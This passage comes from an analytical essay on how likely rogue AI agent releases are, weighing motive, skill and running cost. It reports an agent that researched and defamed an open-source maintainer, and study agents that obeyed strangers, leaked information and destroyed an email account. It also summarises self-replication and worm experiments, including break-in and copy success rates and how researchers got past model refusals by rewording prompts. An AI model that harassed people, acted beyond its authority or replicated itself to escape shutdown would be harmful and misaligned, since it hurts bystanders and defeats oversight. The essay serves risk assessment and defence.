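Critics usually reply that barriers of this kind have been falling quickly, so evidence that they hold is soon out of date. Casanova-Mazet was unimpressed by the mechanism in the Palisade test but thought the trend was new. Within a year, success at the full copying task rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's best models. Open models are following. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that free models have closed the gap with the leading closed ones, and he endorses a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI is lowering barriers for malicious actors. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves put the gap at a few months at most. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also disputes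 the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

This reply is strongest against the argument that laboratory targets are too easy. A model that can exploit only planted flaws this year may manage ordinary company security next year. The gap between the hardware capable models need and what weak devices provide may also shrink. Anthropic projects that a model of around 30 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the one that succeeded in its tests, could have the necessary ability by the end of 2026. The slow set-up and heavy network traffic would remain obstacles.

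The reply also weakens the 2024 judgement that open models add little risk in finding vulnerabilities, which depended on defenders keeping better tools. The reply doesn't affect the method of comparing open models with what attackers already have. Defenders also benefit from open weights. Axios reports that Aisle, a security company, combines closed models with open ones trained on its own expertise, and finds bugs in well-protected software at a fraction of the cost of using leading models alone.

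Sceptics have a stronger case that few released agents will survive than that few people will be able to start one. Better models will repair more of their own faults, and an agent might steal the accounts it needs. But keeping an agent running also depends on what defenders do, and they are improving as well. A rise in a model's success rate against a fixed set of targets doesn't show how long its copies would last once people began to remove them.

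### Patching, monitoring and hosting checks

People who hold this view would work on making targets harder to attack and agents easier to remove before restricting models. Kapoor and Narayanan call this aim resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their precedent is the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds brought down leading websites. Software makers responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing their code automatically, fixing flaws faster and paying outsiders who reported them. Governments did not restrict computers in response. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the improvements took time and that attackers had the advantage for a while.

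They now want AI-assisted attack exercises for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They also want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the models of 2026 have found vulnerabilities faster and in greater numbers, but organisations have not fixed them any faster. Until organisations fix flaws faster, each new discovery may help an agent as much as it helps defenders.

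Monitoring would look for the signs that O'Reilly described, such as very large transfers, and for machines that suddenly start running a model. Hosting checks would make it harder for an agent to rent a replacement server. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies that run open models for customers know which models they are running, and that developers might work with them to watch for misuse. Neither monitoring nor hosting checks would do much about home computers.

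Like Bostrom, Kapoor and Narayanan think limits on models could buy defenders some time, as could testing models before release. But they object to making limits the main defence, because limits depend on a single point of control that cheaper training or the next open model could remove. They say governments find limits tempting because a restriction takes one order to a few companies, whereas protecting thousands of hospitals and small agencies takes legislation, money and cooperation between many bodies. They describe Washington's record on that kind of work as underwhelming.

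## The view that no hostile motive is needed

A third view is that there could be many rogue releases even if few people want to do harm and most released agents soon stop working. People also release agents for much milder reasons, such as curiosity, profit, art or wanting to see what happens. On this view motive was never scarce, and terrorists and lone killers are only a small share of possible releasers. A student's curiosity was enough to release the Morris worm onto the early internet in 1988. The best-documented case involving an AI agent is from February 2026.

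### The MJ Rathbun case

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. By early 2026 they were receiving so many poor contributions written with AI that they had begun requiring a person who understood the code to stand behind every new submission. When an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, recognised the account as an AI agent and closed the request. He had also reserved that task for beginners. In the series of posts that began with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that he spent longer writing up the task than he would have spent making the change himself, in order to help new programmers learn.

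The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words on its blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions to make him look like a hypocrite and had searched the web for personal information about him. The article accused him of acting out of insecurity and fear of competition, and it stated invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects.

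Shambaugh charted the account's activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share and review code. It was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning, and the article appeared eight hours in. Software was almost certainly running the account, since no one person keeps such hours. But somebody could still have told the agent to write the article, as Shambaugh accepted at the time.

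The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had wanted to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He ran it in OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer) and gave it its own accounts. He told it to set up scheduled tasks to find projects, write fixes and submit them by itself. He switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Most of his messages to it were a few words long, such as "What code did you fix?" He said he had neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared. When the agent reported the criticism, he told it to act more professionally.

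He left the agent running for six days after the article appeared, and he gave no clear reason for this. Shambaugh suspects that once the story spread, the operator was too interested in his "social experiment", as he called it, to stop it. The operator then deleted the virtual machine and the server it ran on. That made the agent's internal files unrecoverable, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*

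He did publish the agent's personality file. OpenClaw agents read a text file called SOUL.md, which describes in plain English the character they should play. This one described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, push back when anyone tried to intimidate it, and champion free speech. It also included instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information, with everything else "fair game". The operator may not have written every line, because the agent could edit the file. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no tricks for getting past a model's safeguards and no instructions to hurt anyone.

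If the operator's account is true, nobody ever asked for a defamatory article, so there was no harmful request for a model to refuse.

Much of this account rests on the word of an anonymous man who deleted the evidence. Shambaugh believes him, and puts the chance that a human was posing as the agent at 5 per cent. A more sceptical writer at Gizmodo noticed that a template with blanks for a topic and a "key insight" had appeared on the blog before the article, and thought someone seemed to have been instructing the agent how to blog. That might explain why the agent blogged at all, but not why it attacked Shambaugh. Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario hardly matters, because either way harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace. But it matters a great deal for the question of motive, because if the operator ordered the article, he was a hostile person using an agent he controlled,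 and the case does not support the third view.

Even by the operator's account, this was only partly a rogue release. He neglected the agent, but he could stop it at any time and eventually did. It ran on his server and never had to keep itself running without him.

### Makers who want agents to run by themselves

The operator wanted an agent that did useful work. Other people have built agents for show, or to see something run without its maker.

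In April 2023 an anonymous user gave Auto-GPT, an early agent framework that relied on OpenAI's models, the goal of destroying humanity. The agent, called ChaosGPT, searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, and its maker put videos of it on YouTube. Nothing came of it. The goal was hostile, but someone who films the attempt for an audience probably wants attention or a laugh. The goal a person types into an agent is therefore poor evidence of their motive. MJ Rathbun had the opposite mismatch, because its goal was helpful but it attacked a stranger.

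Researchers in artificial life, who try to build systems with the properties of living things, have had a more serious interest. In 2022 one group put a program that could copy itself and earn money to cover its own running costs on a test version of Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared record maintained by many computers, that can also run programs. The aim, according to *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), was to make agents that live for themselves, "not as a tool for humans". The researchers reported that the program worked and planned to move it to the main network. It was far simpler than an AI agent, and the money on a test network has no real value. But for scientific reasons, the researchers openly wanted to make what most people in this debate fear, a program that sustains itself and serves nobody.

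Spore.fun applied a similar idea to agents that use language models. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a blockchain company, set it up as a contest that its promoters compared to *The Hunger Games*. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), each agent's success depends on a crypto token. A parent agent can produce two child agents when the market values its tokens highly enough, and token holders vote on the children's traits. Agents that do badly die out. A diagram from 2024 shows three generations of agents. Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong presented a case study of the experiment at a 2025 artificial life conference.

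The agents run in trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that are meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing the program inside. The owner can still switch the machine off. Spore.fun's agents also depended on people to buy their tokens, so an agent that nobody found interesting would not breed. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it cites Spore.fun as proof that agents can already hold their own wallets and social media accounts and pay for their own computing, with no human able to intervene. The project is better evidence about motive. Phala provides the kind of sealed computing on which Spore.fun runs, so Tong had an ordinary commercial reason to build it as well as a scientific one.

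### What mild motives do to the claim about motive

The claim that motive is the main limit on releases is false if "motive" means the wish to do harm, because, as these cases show, people without that wish release agents too. If "motive" means any reason at all, the claim is true, since every deliberate release needs someone who wants to do it. But it is then not very informative, because a reason as slight as curiosity is enough, and curiosity is unlikely to run short.

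Even if this argument is right, the main limit on the worst outcomes may still be that few people wish to do harm. That is closer to what Bostrom and Amodei argue, since they worry about mass deaths. The cases here count against extending their argument from weapons to agents, but they don't show that curious people will cause disasters.

Nobody has counted mildly motivated releases, but many people are in a position to make one. Within weeks of OpenClaw's release, Shambaugh wrote that the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.6 million agents registered in the first weeks of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The number of people behind them may be smaller, because one person can register many agents and Moltbook asked only for an unverified account on the social network X. If 1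 in 100 of 200,000 users stopped watching their agents, a share invented for illustration, 2,000 agents would be running unattended. By comparison, Bostrom estimates that more than 8,000 people worldwide would act to destroy civilisation, and presumably only some of them would ever use agent software.

An operator's good intentions also do little for the people an agent harms. Shambaugh sees "a distinction with little difference" between a few bad actors running swarms of agents and many badly supervised agents. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using AI-invented quotations from him, and had to apologise. He thinks he got off lightly because he understood how such agents work and had time to publish his own account the same day.

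The operator kept the agent away from his own computer and accounts but was much less careful about everyone else. In a passage that commenters on Hacker News quoted from his post, he reckoned that at worst the maintainers could reject the code and block the account. He was probably sincere, but he was wrong because he had not imagined that a coding agent might write about people. Good intentions don't help a person foresee what an agent will do. His did help later, when he told the agent to behave better and finally shut it down, which a hostile operator would have had no reason to do. But good intentions provide that protection only while the operator is paying attention.

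An unattended agent can also serve somebody else's motive. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents, four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information or ran destructive commands. In one test, a researcher who did not own the agent emailed it a secret and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking her to confirm, it reset its whole email account and lost access to it.

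The researchers had ignored OpenClaw's own advice not to let untrusted people message an agent, and they were looking for failures rather than measuring their frequency. Still, if strangers can give orders to unattended agents, a malicious person doesn't need to release any. He can look for agents that harmless people have left running, and the number of those depends partly on how many people run agents out of curiosity.

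### Whether only hostile people would make an agent last

Critics of the third view can accept all this and still doubt that it matters much. They can argue that a curious person won't spend weeks making an agent hard to remove, and will turn it off or let the server bill lapse when the novelty wears off or complaints arrive. On this argument, only someone who wanted the damage to continue would bother with backup copies and spare accounts. Curious people would then release many agents, but almost none would last.

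Most of the evidence suggests that casually released agents do little on their own. ChaosGPT came to nothing, and MJ Rathbun's operator shut it down. OpenClaw wakes agents every 30 minutes by default to check for work and lets them schedule their own tasks. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents rarely used these features and kept asking for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. The order "check your email and respond when appropriate" took several days to get right, because the agent kept answering emails it had already answered. The agents also needed a lot of human help to open email accounts. MJ Rathbun worked through the night partly because its operator had told it to set up scheduled tasks. An operator who did less would probably end up with an idle agent.

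Profit is a harder case for this argument. A profitable agent earns more the longer it runs, so its owner has good reason to invest in backups and ways around a ban, even without wishing anyone harm. Whether such an agent could earn enough to cover its costs is a separate question.

But an owner who wants profit has reason to keep control of the agent as well as to keep it running. Owners who keep the passwords, check the accounts and fix what breaks have not made a rogue release. The agent could become one if its owner dies, goes to prison or loses interest. The precautions against platforms and rivals would stay in place and make the agent harder for anyone to stop. Some profit-seekers will also have no interest in the agent's survival. For example, the creator of an agent with its own token can sell their tokens at the height of the publicity.

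For a few people, the program's survival is the whole purpose. The artificial-life researchers wanted programs that would keep running by themselves. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* is a speculative design for agents that let a person go on acting in the world after death. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) speculates about agents that go feral once their owners have died. Neither describes a working system, but someone who wants to be remembered has a reason to build an agent that nobody can switch off, and they can't look after it once they are dead.

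So the reply is right about idle curiosity but wrong that only hostile people would put in the work. People who want an agent to last are probably much rarer than people who just want to try one, but they are also likely to be more skilled, and they may publish what they build. Casual releasers could then download the precautions along with the agent, and their releases would last longer too. The reply also doesn't cover harm that an agent can do quickly, such as MJ Rathbun's article, which appeared eight hours into the agent's run.

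### Duties on the people who run agents

If most releasers mean no harm, governments and platforms can do more by making ordinary operators responsible for the agents they start than by searching for dangerous people. Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce these rules.

Identification would mean labelling an agent's account as an agent's and tying it to a person the platform can reach. Shambaugh says it is currently impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent runs on. Shapira and colleagues note that in February 2026 the United States standards body NIST announced an initiative that prioritises the identity, authorisation and security of agents. A registered contact would have helped in the Matplotlib case, where Shambaugh had to appeal publicly for the owner to come forward.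 But the operator, who said he meant well, deliberately hid his name and spread his use across providers, so he might not have registered. A platform could block unregistered agents from posting, but it would have to distinguish agents from people. It may end up asking everyone for proof of identity, which would disadvantage people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

Rules could also require operators to monitor their agents, answer complaints within a set time and keep records. Six days of inaction would then have been a breach whatever the operator intended, and so would deleting the machine before anyone had examined it.

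Liability matters most where nobody meant any harm. Crimes such as blackmail generally require intent, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict someone who had only told an agent to fix software. A civil rule could make the operator pay for the harm regardless of intent, as the law in many places does with owners whose dogs bite someone. Under such a rule, a person who abandons an agent would remain liable for it until it has stopped, which would give a bored owner a reason to shut it down properly. The rule would do less about owners who can't be found or can't pay, and it might tempt some to destroy the evidence.

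The makers of agent frameworks could act without waiting for a law. For example, OpenClaw's half-hourly check could also stop the agent if its owner had not confirmed for, say, a week that it should keep running. Anyone could remove that limit, because the software is free to modify. An owner who had lost interest probably wouldn't bother, so the agent would stop by itself, but someone who wanted the agent to outlast them would remove the limit before starting it.

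## How much skill open-weight agents now supply

MJ Rathbun's operator knew how to set up a virtual machine and connect an agent to several companies' models. People who expect motive to become the last limit think someone without his knowledge will soon be able to do the same, because the model will supply the knowledge. The skill a release takes depends on what the releaser wants. An agent that only runs on its releaser's own computer needs a model, an agent framework and a goal. An agent that spreads also has to find other machines, get into them, install a working copy on each and start the copy on the same task, with nobody to step in when something breaks.

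Nearly all the experiments concern agents that spread, so they are mainly evidence about s, the share of releases that survive, and less direct evidence about a, the share of motivated people who can get an agent running at all. They measure whether a model can copy itself when told to, which is the right test for a deliberate release because the releaser gives that instruction.

Accidental replicators look less likely. The Palisade paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, cites a December 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute said it had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted, although success on its replication tests had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. The paper also cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the models did try, but under operational pressure and with access to a cluster of machines.

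### Starting a single agent

Someone with a little experience can start an agent in an evening. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes putting a one-billion-parameter Google model on the cheap computer, with 4 GB of memory, that already controlled part of his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules and turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

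Saxton is not a novice, since he writes about AI security, and he tried one very small model. Shapira and colleagues had similar trouble with much larger models. Their agents ran from the start, but getting a simple standing instruction about email right took days. Such trouble hardly matters to someone who releases an agent only to see what it does, because a result like the garage light will satisfy them.

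The releaser may not need to know how to install anything either, if another model can do the installing. Researchers have tested that ability more thoroughly than any other, because an agent needs it to spread.

### Installing a working copy

A working copy of an agent consists of the model's weights, a program that runs them, the agent framework and the instructions. Getting these to work together on an unfamiliar computer is fiddly, because the right software depends on the machine's chips, memory and operating system.

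RepliBench, published in 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, has 86 tasks in 20 families covering four abilities: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights from where they are stored, installing them on new machines, and staying on those machines for long periods. Models attempted each task separately, so none had to do the whole job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families when a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. That scoring is generous, though an unsupervised agent can also retry if it can tell that its earlier attempts failed.

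The AI Security Institute reported that models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a hosting company's website. They struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep their access. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a more alarming result at about the same time, in March 2025. MINT Research's *AI Security and Frontier Hazards* (2026) reports that 11 of the 32 AI systems the team tested transferred the software they needed to a second machine and launched a copy there without further human help. One downloadable model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The two findings are compatible, because the Fudan team gave its systems direct access to the second machine, so they did not have to obtain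 one themselves. By the spring of 2025, then, an open-weight model could often install a copy of itself on another machine if a person gave it access.

Palisade's experiment in May 2026 tested breaking in and installing together. Each run used two simulated machines on a server with GPUs, one running the agent and the other hosting a web application with a single planted weakness. The researchers told the agent, in a single prompt, to break in and set up a copy of a model on the target. A run succeeded if the copy answered a request. The open-weight models copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude models could not, because their weights sit on Anthropic's servers, so they installed the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B instead.

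| Model | Weights | Runs | Refused | Took control of the target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 0 | 36 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 43 | 6 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 40 | 4 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 124 | 77 | 30 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 26 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 31 | 0 | 25 | 4 |
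| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 59 | 11 | 28 | 16 |

The success rates usually quoted count only the runs in which the model did not refuse. On that basis, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of runs (29 of 36) and Qwen3.6-27B in 33 per cent (16 of 48). With so few runs, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 48 per cent.

The Claude rows show that the rise from 6 to 81 per cent in less than a year came almost entirely from installing and repairing software. Claude Opus 4 took control of the target every time, but it moved the weights across in only 8 of 36 runs and hardly ever got a copy running. Claude Opus 4.5 usually moved the weights and often started the software, but few of its copies would answer. Skill at installing and repairing software also helps a releaser who doesn't want to break into anything, because an agent that can fix a failed installation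 can also repair its own.

Palisade's successful targets all had data-centre GPUs, the hardware people normally use to run these models. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published in October 2026 by Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic, reports tests of much smaller models on other hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, got a model running on eight of the nine hardware types the researchers tried. These included Apple computers, a Google AI chip, a small Nvidia board and a PC with a gaming graphics card, according to Tom's Hardware. A model that size fits on a good home computer, so the skill of installing AI models is now free to almost anyone who can run such a model.

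### Getting into the next machine

Security experts objected to the flaws planted in Palisade's targets because they were easy ones of common types. Palisade itself listed other simplifications. The targets had no defensive layers and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them, and the researchers told the agent the target's address. Even so, Qwen3.6-27B failed to get control in 20 of its 48 runs, so breaking in was still a real obstacle for the small open model.

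Telling the agent where to go may remove the hardest part. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 GB, and a target needs GPUs that can run them. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding internet-accessible servers that have such GPUs and that an open-weight model can break into. It did not test searching on that scale.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team from the University of Toronto and its partners, tested something closer to searching for weaknesses. They built a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan its attacks and released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, a mix of Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices. They had seeded the network with weaknesses common in real companies but did not tell the worm which machine had which. They ran the experiment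 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

On average the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Guan and colleagues report that the worm took over 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70 per cent. The worm exploited some flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, by reading the published security notices while it ran. Because it worked out its attacks as it went, patching one flaw would not have stopped it.

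Only machines with a GPU could run the model. On weaker devices, the worm sent queries to an infected GPU machine and acted on the responses, so a security camera could take part in an attack without storing the model's weights. The worm needed no outside model provider as long as one infected GPU machine remained within reach.

Guan and colleagues say on their project page that the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. If growth was steady, going from one machine to about 16 in that time means that each copy made a new one roughly every two days, so R would fall below 1 if defenders removed each copy within two days on average. Palisade cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would put R at five or six, at least until the worm ran short of machines. That median presumably includes many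 intruders who were hiding, whereas the Toronto team deliberately gave its worm no way to hide.

The network also favoured the worm, because every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and say that even basic network segmentation would substantially limit the spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) judges the experiment to be stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. Patching, isolating machines and cancelling stolen passwords would still block the routes it spreads by. However, the worm used a model small enough for one GPU and exploited only known weaknesses, the kind most real attackers use.

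### The skill that went into the software

Palisade and the Toronto team gave their models very different amounts of help. Palisade ran its open models in free, general-purpose agent frameworks that anyone can install, and tuned neither the models nor the software for the task. The Toronto team built its own framework and put a great deal of expertise into it. The framework splits an attack into phases, queries the model separately from several angles before each step, stores what the worm has learned, and supplies advice from security specialists when needed.

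Guan and colleagues did this because small models are known to forget what they found earlier, repeat failed attempts, and write code that doesn't run. Earlier researchers had concluded that such models were too weak to be a serious threat. Guan's team suspects that the models reason well enough and mainly lack knowledge, since a smaller set of weights holds fewer facts. A model might work out that a server has a particular flaw but not remember how to exploit it. The framework supplies the missing facts when the model needs them.

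If they are right, the worm's success doesn't show that a novice with a downloaded model could do the same. Much of the skill came from the people who wrote the framework, and they have withheld its details and the name of the model. Anyone releasing such a worm would have to be an expert or have an expert's software.

But only one person has to write this kind of software, just as only one person has to remove a model's refusals. Guan and colleagues say similar research is probably under way elsewhere, including among criminals and state hackers. If someone publishes a framework as good as theirs, the share of people able to start a spreading agent could jump even if the models don't change. Palisade cites the security company Aisle's finding that small open models with well-designed frameworks can match the leading models on some hacking tasks. The models' general test scores are therefore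 a poor warning sign of such a jump, because it would come from the software around them.

### Doing the whole sequence unaided

In one Palisade test, Qwen3.6-27B combined the steps needed to spread between machines, which an agent can fail to do even when it is good at each step. It started on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India. It broke into each new machine through a different flaw, installed a copy of itself and passed on the original prompt, and the copy then attacked the next machine. The prompt contained no attack code and no information about the later targets. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and Palisade ended it while the last copy could still continue. The researchers had prepared the route in advance, so each copy already had the address of the next target.

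That run shows that a chain is possible, but Palisade's repeated trials give a better idea of how often one would succeed. Excluding refusals, the larger Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in 19 per cent of first-stage runs, 9 per cent at the second stage and 6 per cent at the third. If every stage had to succeed on the first try, only about one chain in a thousand would complete all three.

A replicator doesn't have to succeed on its first try, though. At a success rate of 9 per cent, a copy needs about 11 tries on average to produce one new copy, and Palisade says a successful replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If failures take about as long, a copy that lasts half a day and has enough targets could replace itself, so R could exceed 1 even at this low success rate. But each failure leaves traces on a machine that somebody may be watching, which raises the risk of detection.

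Zhou and Freeman tested whether agents could spread through household devices. They simulated eight Android devices, each with an open maintenance port that had no password, so the agent did not have to break in. The open-weight GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so instead of copying itself, it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. No other open-weight model in the test could finish the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. Tom's Hardware reports that the weaker models could ask a larger model for help but didn't manage to do so usefully. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them.

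For replication to continue past one generation, a copy has to be about as capable as its parent. The devices in this test ended up with a model that could not have done what GLM-5.2 had just done. Switching off the one server that ran GLM-5.2 would have ended the spread, much as closing an account ends an agent that rents its model. Saxton quotes the Anthropic team as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

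Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model finished the whole job, which seems to contradict Zhou and Freeman's finding about small models, but the two tests were hard in different places. Palisade's agent had to break in, but it arrived on a machine like the one it had left, with a powerful GPU and standard software. Anthropic's agent had open access but then had to make a model work on devices designed for watching television, and do so eight times. So a small open model can spread between data-centre machines with easily exploited flaws, but not yet between cheap household devices, even when access is open. Whether enough hijacked devices could supply useful computing power is a question about costs.

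### What refusals add

Even a capable model can leave a releaser without the skill they need if it refuses to help. In Palisade's first test, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs because it treated the task as unauthorised access. It refused in none of the 114 runs in the second test and in 327 of 421 in the third. Its behaviour depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Palisade tried 22 versions and could often get past the refusals by describing the task differently. Qwen3.6-35B did not refuse in any of its 31 runs.

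Closed models weren't consistently stricter. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs, more than half, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 4 of 40.

Refusals may hinder a spreading agent more than they hinder the person who releases it. That person can reword a refused prompt and needs only one version that works, but later copies receive the same prompt with nobody there to change it. The third test produced a working copy in 6 of 421 runs, or about 1.4 per cent, when refusals are counted, and in 6 per cent when they are left out. If an agent refuses to continue, its chain of copies ends. That protection disappears when someone uses a version of the model with its refusals trained out, and every copy inherits that change.

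### How far open models lag behind

The current abilities of closed models partly determine what open-weight models will be able to do next. Kapoor and Narayanan put the lag at a few months at most, and Klempner thinks open models fall furthest behind on the hardest tasks. Palisade's results measure the lag on copying itself. The fairest comparison is between Qwen3.5-122B and the Claude models, because they all installed the same weights. Qwen3.5-122B scored 19 per cent, close to the 16 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out about six months before the paper. No open model in the test came near the 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, which was then three months old. On this task, open models were therefore between three and six months behind Anthropic's.

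The lag behind OpenAI looks shorter. Qwen3.6-27B matched the 33 per cent for GPT-5.4, which was released only two months earlier. But the test favoured the open model in two ways. GPT-5.4 had to move the large Qwen model, while Qwen3.6-27B moved its own much smaller weights. The open models' runs also used one agent to break in and a fresh one to do the installation. Palisade's targets were easy, and the lag may be longer on harder tasks, as Klempner thinks.

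Open-weight models lag closed ones by three to six months, so when a closed model becomes good at copying itself, defenders have about that long before anyone can download the same ability. Palisade expects the Qwen models' success rate to keep rising as they get closer to the closed models.

Models small enough to run on household devices may need to improve more. Zhou and Freeman project that a model with 30 billion parameters could do the job by the end of 2026. They measured past progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one figure, and assumed the same rate would continue. That is a reasonable way to estimate general ability, but it is less reliable for a single task. Success at copying can jump while general scores rise smoothly, as it did between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so the projected date could be too early or too late. Of the two Qwen models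 with 35 billion parameters that Palisade tested, the older never made a working copy, while its successor managed 4 in 31 runs.

### What the experimenters still provided

The experiments differ in what they left to the model, so each part of the job has its own answer.

| Part of the job | Who did it in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Installing a model on an unfamiliar computer | The model, even with nine billion parameters |
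| Breaking into a machine with a known, easy flaw | The model, using free software |
| Finding the weak points in a varied network | A small open model, with a framework written by security researchers |
| Finding powerful, poorly defended machines on the internet | Nobody: the researchers built or named the targets |
| Hiding, and coming back after removal | Nobody: no defenders were present |
| Choosing instructions that work | The researchers |

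The last row is easy to overlook because Palisade calls its chain the work of a single prompt, which was true at the moment of release. But its researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments in all, and they knew which models to choose, how to let the agent act without asking permission, and why runs failed. Runs often failed because the model had run out of room to keep track of its task or a transfer had timed out. Someone who understood these causes could fix them, but a novice might see only that the agent had stopped.

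None of these teams tested untrained people, so nobody knows whether novices would match the success rates of Palisade's researchers. Hong and colleagues ran such a test for laboratory biology, and a similar trial with AI agents would be straightforward if the targets were isolated machines.

For a release that only has to run, *a* is probably close to 1 among people who can already install software and follow instructions, and the models now help with the rest. For a release that spreads by breaking into machines, *a* is lower, and more of the missing skill lies in the agent software than in the model. Software built by experts could supply that skill to everyone at once, so the current shortage of people able to make such a release is only a weak reason to expect a shortage next year.

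## Who pays for a released agent to keep running

Anyone who can install software can probably now start an agent, but every step the agent takes uses chips and electricity. Researchers at the security company Symantec wrote in October 2026 that "running a model always costs someone money", according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). That money can come from the person who released the agent, customers who buy its work, people it cheats, or the owners of computers it hijacks.

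### What a month costs

Qu and colleagues quote an operating cost of about a dollar an hour for MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model. The figure comes from the model's developer and holds only for certain set-ups. At that rate, an agent that ran continuously would cost about $720 over a 30-day month. Many agents are idle most of the time, and one that woke every half hour and worked for two minutes would run for 48 hours a month and cost about $48.

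At that price, a company presumably runs the model for many customers at once and charges each for what they use. An agent with its own copy of the weights has to rent whole chips and pay for them even while it is idle. For illustration, the table is based on assumed prices of $2 an hour to rent a GPU with 80 GB of memory and 20 cents a kilowatt-hour for electricity.

| Arrangement | Cost for 30 days | Who can cut it off |
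|---|---|---|
| Provider's model at $1 an hour, always working | $720 | The provider |
| Provider's model at $1 an hour, two minutes' work every half hour | $48 | The provider |
| Small open-weight model on one rented GPU | $1,440 | The hosting company |
| One-terabyte open-weight model on 13 rented GPUs | $18,720 | The hosting company |
| Small open-weight model on a home computer drawing 400 watts | $58 | The householder |

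It takes at least 13 of these GPUs to hold a terabyte. The model also needs working memory, though people often compress weights to fit them on fewer chips. A hundred copies could share the 13 GPUs for about $187 each, but the hosting company could then stop all hundred by ending one rental. Independence is therefore expensive for a replicator that carries its own weights and has to pay for its own chips.

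### When the releaser pays

Launching an agent costs almost nothing. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an early 2026 essay about agents that spread by copying their instructions, points out that about 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Everything else is free to download. Several companies, including Oracle and Render, offer small servers for free, and one is enough if the model runs elsewhere.

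The releaser then has to keep paying. Many people could afford $48 a month, but most hobbyists would probably stop paying at $720. The agent stops when the credit runs out unless it has another source of money.

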